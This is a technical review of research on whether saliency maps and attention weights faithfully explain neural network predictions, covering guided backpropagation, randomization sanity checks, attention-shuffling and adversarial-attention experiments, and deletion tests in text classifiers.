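Matching histograms only weakly support this step, because shuffling a unit's weights changes which patterns the unit responds to without changing the histogram. The experiments are therefore the main evidence for the claim that the maps do not depend on the class in trained networks.

### Tests on random and trained networks

In a three-layer network with random weights and 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, only guided backpropagation produced an image with a recognizable cat. Adding max-pooling made the cat recognizable in DeconvNet's image too, as the theory predicts. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced fine details of the photograph, including background that disappears when the network is trained.

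Small filters mattered a great deal. Nie and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with fully connected units, each of which takes the whole image as input. With 4,096 units, all three methods returned noise. Even after they shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 units, guided backpropagation gave a poorer picture than it did in a convolutional network with 64 filters. A fully connected unit has to restore all 12,288 numbers of the shrunken photograph, whereas a 7 × 7 colour filter has to restore a patch of only 147.

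To measure the effect of the class, the researchers picked two logits at random for each of 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed the distance between the two logits' heatmaps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation, whether VGG-16 had random or trained weights. In the trained network, DeconvNet's maps differed slightly more than those of guided backpropagation.

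In another experiment, the researchers added a faint disturbance to a photograph of a panda, which made the trained VGG-16 classify it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient's map changed a lot, but the maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation barely changed.

The clearest evidence comes from networks with partly trained weights. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they extended the trained part through the convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation map showed less and less of the background. Once the trained part reached the last block of convolutional layers, the map hardly changed further, even when they also loaded the fully connected layers, which turn visual patterns into a choice of class.

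They also randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest trained. Randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred the picture. Randomizing one in the third block brought back much of the background without blurring the picture, and randomizing one in the fifth block had neither effect.

These results are convincing evidence about guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, but weaker evidence about the merits of the plain gradient. Two unrelated noise patterns are far apart, so a noisy method does well on any test that rewards change. The plain gradient's maps were also far apart in the random VGG-16, even though that network hasn't been trained to distinguish classes. A large distance shows that the map depends on the logit, but Nie and colleagues also describe the plain gradient as highlighting the pixels that matter to the decision, which their experiments don't check.

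### Pale pixels in a map that ignores the class

A map that barely changes with the predicted class doesn't faithfully explain the prediction, but this doesn't show that the network used the pale pixels. For example, if no convolutional filter responds to a blank wall in the background of a photograph, the wall is pale in the map for every class and has no effect on any logit. The map is then correct about the wall, even though it doesn't help explain why the network predicted "tabby".

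The same analysis also gives stronger reasons not to infer that the network ignores a low-scoring pixel. One is that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set negative signals to zero when they pass back through a ReLU. Suppose the logit is −2 · ReLU(x) and x = 1. Setting x to 0 would raise the logit from −2 to 0, so the network uses this pixel as evidence against the class. The plain gradient is −2, but both methods give the pixel a score of zero.

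The two theorems together imply another kind of false negative. In the random three-layer network, guided backpropagation returns roughly the image itself, so a dark pixel with a value of zero gets a score near zero. By Theorem 2, the true gradient at that pixel is typically as large as anywhere else, so changing it slightly would typically affect the logit as much as changing a bright pixel by the same amount. This argument is exact only for random networks, and Nie and colleagues didn't measure how often trained networks produce false negatives of either kind.

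None of this applies to the plain gradient, which keeps negative signals and doesn't copy the image. Its known weakness is the flat regions described earlier.

### Other altered gradients that lose the class

Guided backpropagation is one of many methods that replace the gradient with another backward signal. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight of them and found that seven produce maps that hardly depend on the network's later layers.

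Several of the seven, including a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose there are two pixels, and every layer applies a matrix with the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). A signal that starts as (1, 0) for "cat" becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). A signal that starts as (0, 1) for "dog" becomes (0.496, 0.504) after the same three layers, so the two maps are practically identical.

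Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, apart from special cases such as matrices with columns at right angles to each other. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting signal into a multiple of one fixed vector, and rescaling the map removes the multiple. In the worst case, the network's last layer can only change the map's overall strength or flip its sign.

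They checked this on 200 images with VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small network. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which looks at small windows of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. When they switched from the correct logit to a random one, the SSIM stayed very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way and fell to between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They also started the backward pass from random vectors instead of a logit. With most methods these vectors had become almost parallel by the time they reached the input.

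DeepLIFT was the only altered method that passed. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and it lets positive and negative signals influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged like the others. This is good evidence that discarding negative signals causes the convergence.

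The rank-1 theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, because their extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear, so it is no longer a product of fixed matrices. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues object that each theory therefore explains only some of the methods, even though the maps look similar. They prove a more general version of Theorem 1. It allows any random filters that average to zero and favour no direction, and it covers LRP and two related methods along with guided backpropagation. They interpret the maps as showing the information the network takes from the input, not as scores for pixels. If they are right, it is a mistake to read a pale pixel as a low score.

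Sixt and colleagues suggest that few users noticed the problem because people blamed strange heatmaps on the network, and because the standard collections of test images mostly have one object per picture. If the only object is a cat, a map of the cat looks right for whatever class the user asks about. They add that the problem may do little harm in some applications. For example, signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan may be local patterns that early layers can detect, and the rest of the scan may contain no evidence for a different answer.

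### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test for any heatmap method. The test compares a trained network's heatmap with one made after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. If the two look alike, the method can't be showing what the network learned. The researchers randomized the weights progressively from the last layer to the first, and also one layer at a time. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it had to memorize, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

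The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In one example, the network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation's map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from its map for a network with entirely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that draws outlines without using a neural network. Its output can still look like a sensible explanation.

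With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once. The formula includes the input's distance from the baseline, so the input's outline remains visible even when the gradient is random. The difference between a trained network and a random one is not visible in an unsigned heatmap, which omits the signs.

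Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code Adebayo and colleagues used for guided backpropagation had kept its maps identical when the early layers changed. The maps that Sixt and colleagues produced did change with those layers. But randomizing the last layer still had no effect on guided backpropagation, so the main finding still held. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradient unaltered were sensitive to random weights.

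### Objections to the randomization test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images distorts the test. In a picture of a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so their heatmaps could be similar and both be right.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network should disregard part of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted both photographs in an untrained network but only the espresso in the trained one. Both methods pass this version of the test, and they see no reason in it to prefer either.

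Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, not different classes in one network, so their result is compatible with that of Nie and colleagues. According to Nie and colleagues, trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain in guided backpropagation's map. If training makes those layers discard the baboon, the map will change, even if the new map is the same for every logit. Guided backpropagation is therefore not entirely independent of the model.

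*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on tests that randomize the network's weights. But they predicted how the output changed when parts of the image were blurred better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did.

Part of their explanation is that the randomization test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

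(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical maps give 1 and two unrelated noise patterns give 0.005. A random number generator would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which helps them pass.

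Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the test randomizes only the upper layers. If the unchanged lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so the pixel's score should be low both before and after randomization. In their example, they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, and grass and the surface of a lake stayed pale in the map. The argument is sound, and it also applies to comparisons between classes. All of a network's logits share the same lower layers, so some similarity between the maps for "tabby" and "busby" is legitimate.

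The example is less persuasive than the logic because Binder and colleagues used LRP, one of the disputed methods, both to make the maps and to judge that the grass was irrelevant to the lower layers. They could have checked that judgment independently by changing the grass and measuring the twelfth layer's response.

Binder and colleagues also give an example that doesn't depend on any heatmap. ResNet-34 has connections that carry signals around its layers, and its logits often remained correlated with the original ones after the researchers randomized a single layer. If the output barely changes, an accurate explanation shouldn't change much either. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation has to depend on the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change.

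### Randomization tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the test routinely, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten arbitrarily chosen layers and measures how much the heatmaps change. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies the original procedure to Aurora, a weather forecasting model. When all the weights were random, integrated gradients and two other methods produced nearly constant maps. *GeoXplain* treats passing the test as necessary but not as proof that the maps are scientifically valid. That caution is justified, because a good heatmap would still pass if it were inverted so that all the important features became pale.

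Some authors still conclude too much from these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its image classifier's maps changed considerably when the weights were random, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't show that, because maps of noise would also have changed. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods still lists guided backpropagation as the example of a method that fails sanity checks, without mentioning the complication that Yona and Greenfeld found.

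Whether maps appear to change can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps from a method called SplitLRP. The maps had hardly changed by rank correlation (about 1.00) or a comparison of edge directions (about 0.99), but their SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56, which suggests a large change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a medical image classifier's built-in heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomization, which looks like a clear failure of the randomization test. But the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, so it did not reflect the change in which patches scored highest.

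The criticism by Binder and colleagues has changed some of this practice. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites it and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately reports rank correlation and edge directions instead of SSIM. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth's weather and climate, adds a control that fits the findings of Nie and colleagues. It compares the trained model's heatmap with heatmaps from five sets of random weights, and it also compares each heatmap with the input, which would reveal a method that merely copies its input.

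## Changing the attention weights of a trained model

Attention weights are used to explain a model's output, but they are also part of the computation that produces it. Each weight multiplies a hidden state, so an experimenter can overwrite the weights, keep everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. Jain and Wallace did this with text models in 2019 and found that the output often hardly changed. Researchers have argued ever since about what this result implies.

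The experiments covered ten datasets. Seven were for two-way classification. Five of these contained film reviews (IMDB and the shorter SST), tweets that may mention a drug's side effects, 20 Newsgroups posts about hockey or baseball, and business or world news from AG News. The other two contained hospital discharge summaries, which the models classified by diabetes diagnosis in one and by type of anemia in the other. Two more datasets were for question answering, one built from CNN articles and the other, bAbI, from simple artificial stories. In the last, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

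Most of the models used a BiLSTM, a two-way recurrent encoder that mixes information between words. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained models with an "averaging" encoder, which transforms each word separately, so a low weight on a hidden state in those models is also a low weight on the corresponding word.

### Agreement with other scores

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention weights rank words in the same order as two other scores: the gradient, and the change in the output when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of words in the two rankings:

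τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose ranking four words by attention gives "waste", "movie", "sleep", "minutes", and ranking them by the effect of leaving each one out gives "waste", "sleep", "movie", "minutes". The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

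| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leaving words out | Averaging encoder: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The ranges cover the averages for different classes. A τ of 0.37 means about 68% of pairs agree, compared with 50% by chance. With the averaging encoder, the correlation with gradients was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the difference by mixing words, which is plausible because the averaging encoder does no mixing.

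Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, which is a serious weakness when the question is about pale words. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs. If ten words matter and the other 169 hardly do, then in 89% of the pairs neither word matters much. Two rankings that agreed perfectly about the ten and put the rest in unrelated orders would have a τ of only about 0.11. So τ can be low even when all the pale words in a heatmap have negligible effects.

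Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise, and that agreement could be strong only for the top few words. They reply that such noise should also weaken the correlation between gradient scores and the scores from leaving words out. On average, the correlation between those two was more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either with attention. The correlation between attention and leaving words out was also about 0.375 higher for the averaging encoder. This is a good reply to the claim that noise explains the whole result, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement concerns words that matter. An average τ also can't identify an individual low-scoring word that the model used.

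### Shuffling the weights and searching for new ones

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of each input fixed, shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review in which "waste" stands out, the median change was 0.006. The output also changed little for many inputs in the other datasets, even when one word had most of the attention.

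The third test was a search for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged. For each input, an optimizer maximized the JSD between the two sets of weights while keeping the TVD between the two outputs within 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. The JSD often came close to its maximum of 0.69. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original attention was sharply concentrated.

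The main exception was the Diabetes task. When the model had identified a patient as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternatives fairly similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes and that the prediction drops when the model doesn't attend to them. For patients without the diagnosis, the weights were as easy to replace as in the other tasks, perhaps because no particular word shows that a disease is absent.

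### What an unchanged output shows

These tests show that the attention heatmap does not determine the output, but they do not show that the model used the words with low attention weights. Two toy models demonstrate this.

Suppose three words have the values 2, 2 and 2, with attention weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. In model A, each hidden state contains only its own word's value, while in model B each contains the average of all three. Both models output 2 however the weights are shuffled, because all the hidden states are equal. If the third word's value changes from 2 to −2 while the weights stay fixed, model A's output falls only to 1.8, so the third word had little influence, as its low weight suggests. Model B's output falls to 0.67, because the third word reaches the output through every hidden state.

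The shuffling test gives the same result for both models, but the heatmap is misleading only for model B. An experimenter has to change the input words rather than the attention weights to tell the models apart. Jain and Wallace's experiments therefore do not establish the conclusion that the 2026 paper *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* draws from them, that different attention patterns can implement the same computation. The paper is right that the outputs matched, but a computation that relies on other hidden states can produce the same output.

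A large change in the output after shuffling is also limited evidence that the model ignores low-attention words. It shows that the attention weights matter, as they did for diabetic patients, but a BiLSTM could still have carried information from low-attention words into high-attention positions.

Jain and Wallace list further limits. They do not treat gradients or the effect of leaving words out as the truth about what a model uses, and they say that how strongly attention should correlate with these measures is subjective. They tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly with recurrent encoders, and did not test translation or other tasks with structured outputs. They also note that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the substitute weights.

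### Objections to the substitute weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing. They objected to the shuffling and the search.

One complaint is that the attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states and is trained together with the rest of the model. An experimenter who sets the weights by hand may choose values the layer would never produce, so the substitute heatmap does not describe any trained model. This is a good reason not to treat the original and substitute heatmaps as equally good explanations. It is a weaker objection to the intervention itself, since replacing a component is a reasonable way to find out how much the output depends on it. In Jain and Wiegreffe's joint retrospective, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), Jain agrees that the attention model is the proper object of study,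 but asks why people then show heatmaps for a handful of examples.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that the search had too much freedom. Its success is unsurprising because an average IMDB review has 179 weights, which only have to sum to 1 and keep the model's output, a single number, roughly the same. That leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can move. The search also started afresh for each review, so it didn't have to find a rule that works for more than one.

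They added that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", a heatmap that highlights "awful" is not false just because one that highlights "dreadful" would also account for the prediction. That is fair, but it also means that a heatmap may show only one of several sufficient reasons, so we can't conclude that the model ignored the words left pale. Jain and Wallace argue that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations in such cases. Jain later granted that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used.

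To learn how large a difference in attention weights is unusual, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same model with eight random seeds, which set its starting weights. On SST the attention weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes they varied a great deal between seeds for patients without the diagnosis, so it is less impressive that the search found very different weights for those patients.

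The seed experiment doesn't necessarily help the case for attention as an explanation, though. If retrained models give high attention to different words, each heatmap may describe its own model accurately but be a poor guide to what the task requires.

### Tasks that do not need attention

Another objection concerns the choice of datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models whose attention gave every hidden state equal weight and compared their F1 scores with those of ordinary models. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds; 1 is perfect.) With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. It fell more on Diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

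Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets. Dropping them removes some of the most striking evidence against attention as explanation, because 20 Newsgroups had the weakest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results. But people can still draw heatmaps from a model trained on a task that doesn't need attention, and the heatmaps won't show that the weights hardly matter.

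The comparison also involves two separately trained models. A particular model may depend on attention even if the task does not require it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tested for both kinds of dependence. On IMDB, a model trained with uniform attention weights was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model. Making the weights uniform only after ordinary training reduced accuracy by 6.3 points. The ordinary model therefore relied on its learned weights to some extent, although a model trained without them was almost as accurate.

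Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights on a wider range of tasks. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 11 points when the input was a single text, and by 28 to 69 points when it was a pair of texts, such as a story and a question about it. On SNLI, one model dropped from 75.7% to 34.7%, which is close to chance for three classes. On one translation task, a standard quality score fell from 31.3 to 1.6.

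The models' design largely explains the difference. In the models for text pairs, the second text can influence the answer only through the attention weights on the first, so shuffling those weights removes its influence. For single texts, Vashishth and colleagues prove that attention can act as a gate, strengthening or weakening each hidden state according to its own content. They argue that gate values do not reveal a model's reasoning, but that attention weights do when the task involves two texts.

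The results are convincing evidence that Jain and Wallace's shuffling result does not extend to every task. The positive claim is harder to accept for words with low attention weights, because scrambling all the weights at once tests whether they matter as a set, not whether the model ignores a particular word.

### Training a whole model to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter did more than object. If weights are part of a model, they reasoned, a fair test should produce a complete model that attends to different words and still makes the same predictions. They trained an "adversary" to copy an ordinary model's outputs while moving its attention away from that model's. For each input, the training loss was

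TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The subscripts a and b stand for the adversary and the ordinary (base) model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and a larger λ pushes the adversary harder to attend differently. The same trained parameters had to work for every input, so the adversary had far less freedom than a separate search for each review.

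Adversarial training still largely succeeded in changing the attention weights. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average JSD of 0.405 from the original weights at a TVD of 0.014. Its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. With no pressure to attend differently, the TVD was already 0.011, so moving the attention this far added only 0.003 to the TVD. With more pressure, the JSD rose to 0.615 at a TVD of 0.022.

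On the Diabetes dataset, it was harder to change the attention weights without affecting the predictions. A JSD of 0.409 came with a TVD of only 0.015, but at a JSD of 0.646 the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but that Jain and Wallace's search considerably exaggerated how easy it is.

They then tested whether the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones. They trained a simple classifier that processed each word without access to its neighbours and had to combine the words using weights from another model. The table compares its F1 scores with those of the full BiLSTM models.

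| Dataset | BiLSTM with its own weights | BiLSTM with uniform weights | Word-level classifier with the BiLSTM's weights | Word-level classifier with the adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

The word-level classifier performed well with the original weights. On all four datasets, it did better with them than with weights it learned itself, which gave a score of 0.888 on IMDb. It performed poorly with the adversary's weights on every dataset except Anemia, where those weights differed less from the originals and positive cases outnumber negative ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter, and that an adversary can't easily imitate this.

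That is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but it concerns which words are informative about the label rather than which words the BiLSTM used. A word that the simple classifier doesn't need could still influence the BiLSTM.

The poor performance of the adversary's attention weights on IMDb strengthens the case that a model can use words with low weights. The adversary had an F1 score of 0.905 when it used its own BiLSTM. The word-level classifier scored only 0.700 with the same weights, although it could reach 0.905 with weights that favoured informative words. The adversary therefore judged reviews very well even though the words it emphasized were a poor basis for doing so. Most likely it got its information from words with low weights, either because the encoder had copied that information into the emphasized positions or because those words' own hidden states made large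 contributions. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test this explanation by changing the low-weight words. They had also trained the adversary to behave this way, so the result shows what an accurate model can do, not what ordinary models usually do.

Their conclusions are more moderate than the paper's title suggests. They confirm that adversarial weights exist for BiLSTM models on some classification tasks, and say that this should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction. They defend a weaker use of attention, in which people treat a heatmap as a plausible rationale. In their 2023 retrospective, Jain and Wiegreffe agree that attention in such models can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and the model.

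### Disagreement between methods as evidence

After 2019, several researchers treated a stronger correlation with other attribution methods as a sign that their version of attention was more faithful. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked whether those other methods agree with each other. They compared attention with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, and with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations to Shapley values.

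In DistilBERT, a small transformer, attention had a τ of 0.05 to 0.27 with the other methods. If that means attention fails the test, the other methods fail it too, because their τ with one another was only 0.003 to 0.29, excluding pairs in which one method was built on the other. Even the two approximations to Shapley values, which are meant to estimate the same quantity, had a τ of only 0.04 to 0.18 with each other.

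Neely and colleagues also found that similar heatmaps can have unrelated rankings. For a sentence saying a film was about as interesting as an insurance commercial, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average τ was 0.01. Neely and colleagues add that there may be no single ideal ranking, and recommend no longer using agreement to evaluate attention.

Their results for BiLSTMs, the setting that Jain and Wallace studied most, give more support to Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, the five other methods correlated with one another at 0.56 to 0.94, while attention correlated with them at only 0.20 to 0.25. But several of the other methods rely on gradients and could share the same errors, so this doesn't prove that attention was wrong.

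If two rankings disagree, they cannot both be faithful rankings of the same quantity. The disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, and they may measure different quantities. Disagreement with the effect of leaving a word out is more useful than disagreement with another heatmap, because leaving a word out changes the input.

Neely and colleagues suggest instead checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task. This tests plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

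### More attention on chosen tokens in transformers

Transformers make it harder to decide which heatmap to look at. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a language model with 40 layers of 40 heads, reading 100 tokens, produces about 160,000 attention patterns. They think attention is no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions on the tasks researchers now care about, but that it is still important for understanding how transformers work in general.

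Recent experiments usually add a constant to the attention scores of chosen tokens before the softmax, which then rescales the weights. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this for articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models. They suspected that these tokens pass along information from earlier in the text, and that more attention to them would help the models use distant context.

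Average attention at these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but performance did not consistently improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.53 points at longer ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points. However, inserting new commas at clause boundaries helped at some distances in most of the models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive.

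The evidence for this result is limited. Dangal and Shakya verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, not at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where they report no benefit. The LLaMA results rest on two random seeds. The models had at most about 3.2 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions.

The shift is also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by 7.4 relative to tokens without the boost, so a group with 10% of a head's attention should end up with about 45%. The measured rise was only 16% to 24%. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, equals the average for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have included tokens that received no boost.

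A separate experiment tested whether the models could recall one of four invented facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. Fading attention would predict this result, because OPT-1.3B's attention faded less with distance, although Dangal and Shakya describe it as the opposite of what fading attention would predict. The change within OPT-1.3B is better evidence for their view. Its recall rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while its average attention fell by about 70%. But moving the fact further away also changed the spacing between the facts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

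Boosting attention can change what a model does. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, added a constant to the attention scores of the instruction in a prompt, across all heads and layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On 15 tasks, this matched or beat the other methods they tried for making the model follow instructions. Too large a constant made the model neglect the rest of the prompt. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, also improved instruction following, using a boost that adapts to how much attention the chosen text already gets.

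The technique is nearly the same as Dangal and Shakya's, so the different outcomes must come from the choice of tokens, the model or the task. An instruction contains information that the model can act on, and more weight on it increases that information's effect, while a comma may have little more to contribute. This fits the arithmetic of attention, in which the effect of moving weight depends on how different the vectors are. Neither experiment shows that a token had no influence before its low weight was boosted.

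A third kind of intervention stops the weights from responding to the text. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, chose the heads whose patterns varied least between texts and, halfway through training, replaced each one's weights with a fixed pattern based on its average. With a quarter of all heads fixed, perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose by only 0.77% in a small model and 0.51% in one with a billion parameters. This method resembles the older uniform baseline and has the same limitation, because the models could adapt during the rest of their training. In such a head, a token can get a low weight simply because of its position. The head still adds up vectors that depend on the words, so its weights are very weak evidence of what it takes from each word.

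Fixing the attention weights of every head lowers performance more. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) attributes most of the performance gap between fixed and ordinary attention to the loss of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A head that looks something up needs weights that depend on the text. So do the question-answering models that lost most of their accuracy when Vashishth and colleagues shuffled their attention weights.

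## Removing features and watching the decision

Shuffling all the attention weights can't show whether a particular weight mattered. Serrano and Smith instead deleted hidden states from trained text classifiers, one at a time and in groups, and recorded when the decision changed. Deletion comes closer than most tests to what people mean when they ask whether a model ignored something. Much of the later work tries to make deletion more reliable.

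### Twenty-four classifiers

Serrano and Smith used four datasets. For Yahoo Answers, the model sorts questions into ten topics. The other three consist of reviews, and the model predicts each review's rating, with ten classes for IMDB and five for Amazon and Yelp. Average text length ranges from 73 words (Amazon) to 395 (IMDB).

Half of the models were hierarchical attention networks, which use one attention layer to combine words into sentence vectors and another to combine the sentence vectors into a document vector. Serrano and Smith tested only the final layer, which typically covers ten or fewer sentences. The other models were "flat", with a single attention layer over all the words. Each design came in three versions: one with a recurrent encoder that reads the whole text, one with a convolutional encoder in which each hidden state draws on only two neighbours to each side, and one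 with no encoder.

Serrano and Smith deleted a hidden state by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training, and the final layer's output might change because of the shrinkage rather than the missing content. Suppose three hidden states each have the value 2, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the weighted sum is 2. Deleting the first state without rescaling reduces the sum to 0.8, but with rescaling it stays at 2.

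### Deleting one hidden state

For each text, they compared the effect of deleting the hidden state with the highest weight to that of deleting a random one. In the vast majority of cases, deleting the highest-weighted state changed the output probabilities more. In most of the exceptions, the two weights hardly differed.

Although these results favor attention, the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the highest weight exceeded the randomly chosen one by 0.4. In the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, deleting the highest-weighted sentence changed only about 9% to 14% of decisions, depending on the dataset.

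Serrano and Smith suspect that the evidence is spread over the text. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. The same redundancy lets max(x₁, x₂) survive the loss of either feature. If the decision usually survives the deletion of the highest-scoring sentence, then surviving the deletion of a low-scoring one is very weak evidence that the model ignored it.

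### Which order flips the decision soonest

A better test would find the smallest set of hidden states whose removal flips the decision, and check whether attention ranks those states highest. But a review with 16 sentences has 65,536 possible sets. Instead of searching them all, Serrano and Smith deleted hidden states from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision flipped. They then compared how many deletions different rankings needed.

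Besides attention and random orders, they tried ordering by gradient, the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. This differs from the gradient saliency that people display on words. In the simple attention layer described earlier, it roughly ranks hidden states by how strongly each would support the predicted class per unit of weight. They also tried ordering by the product of this gradient and the attention weight.

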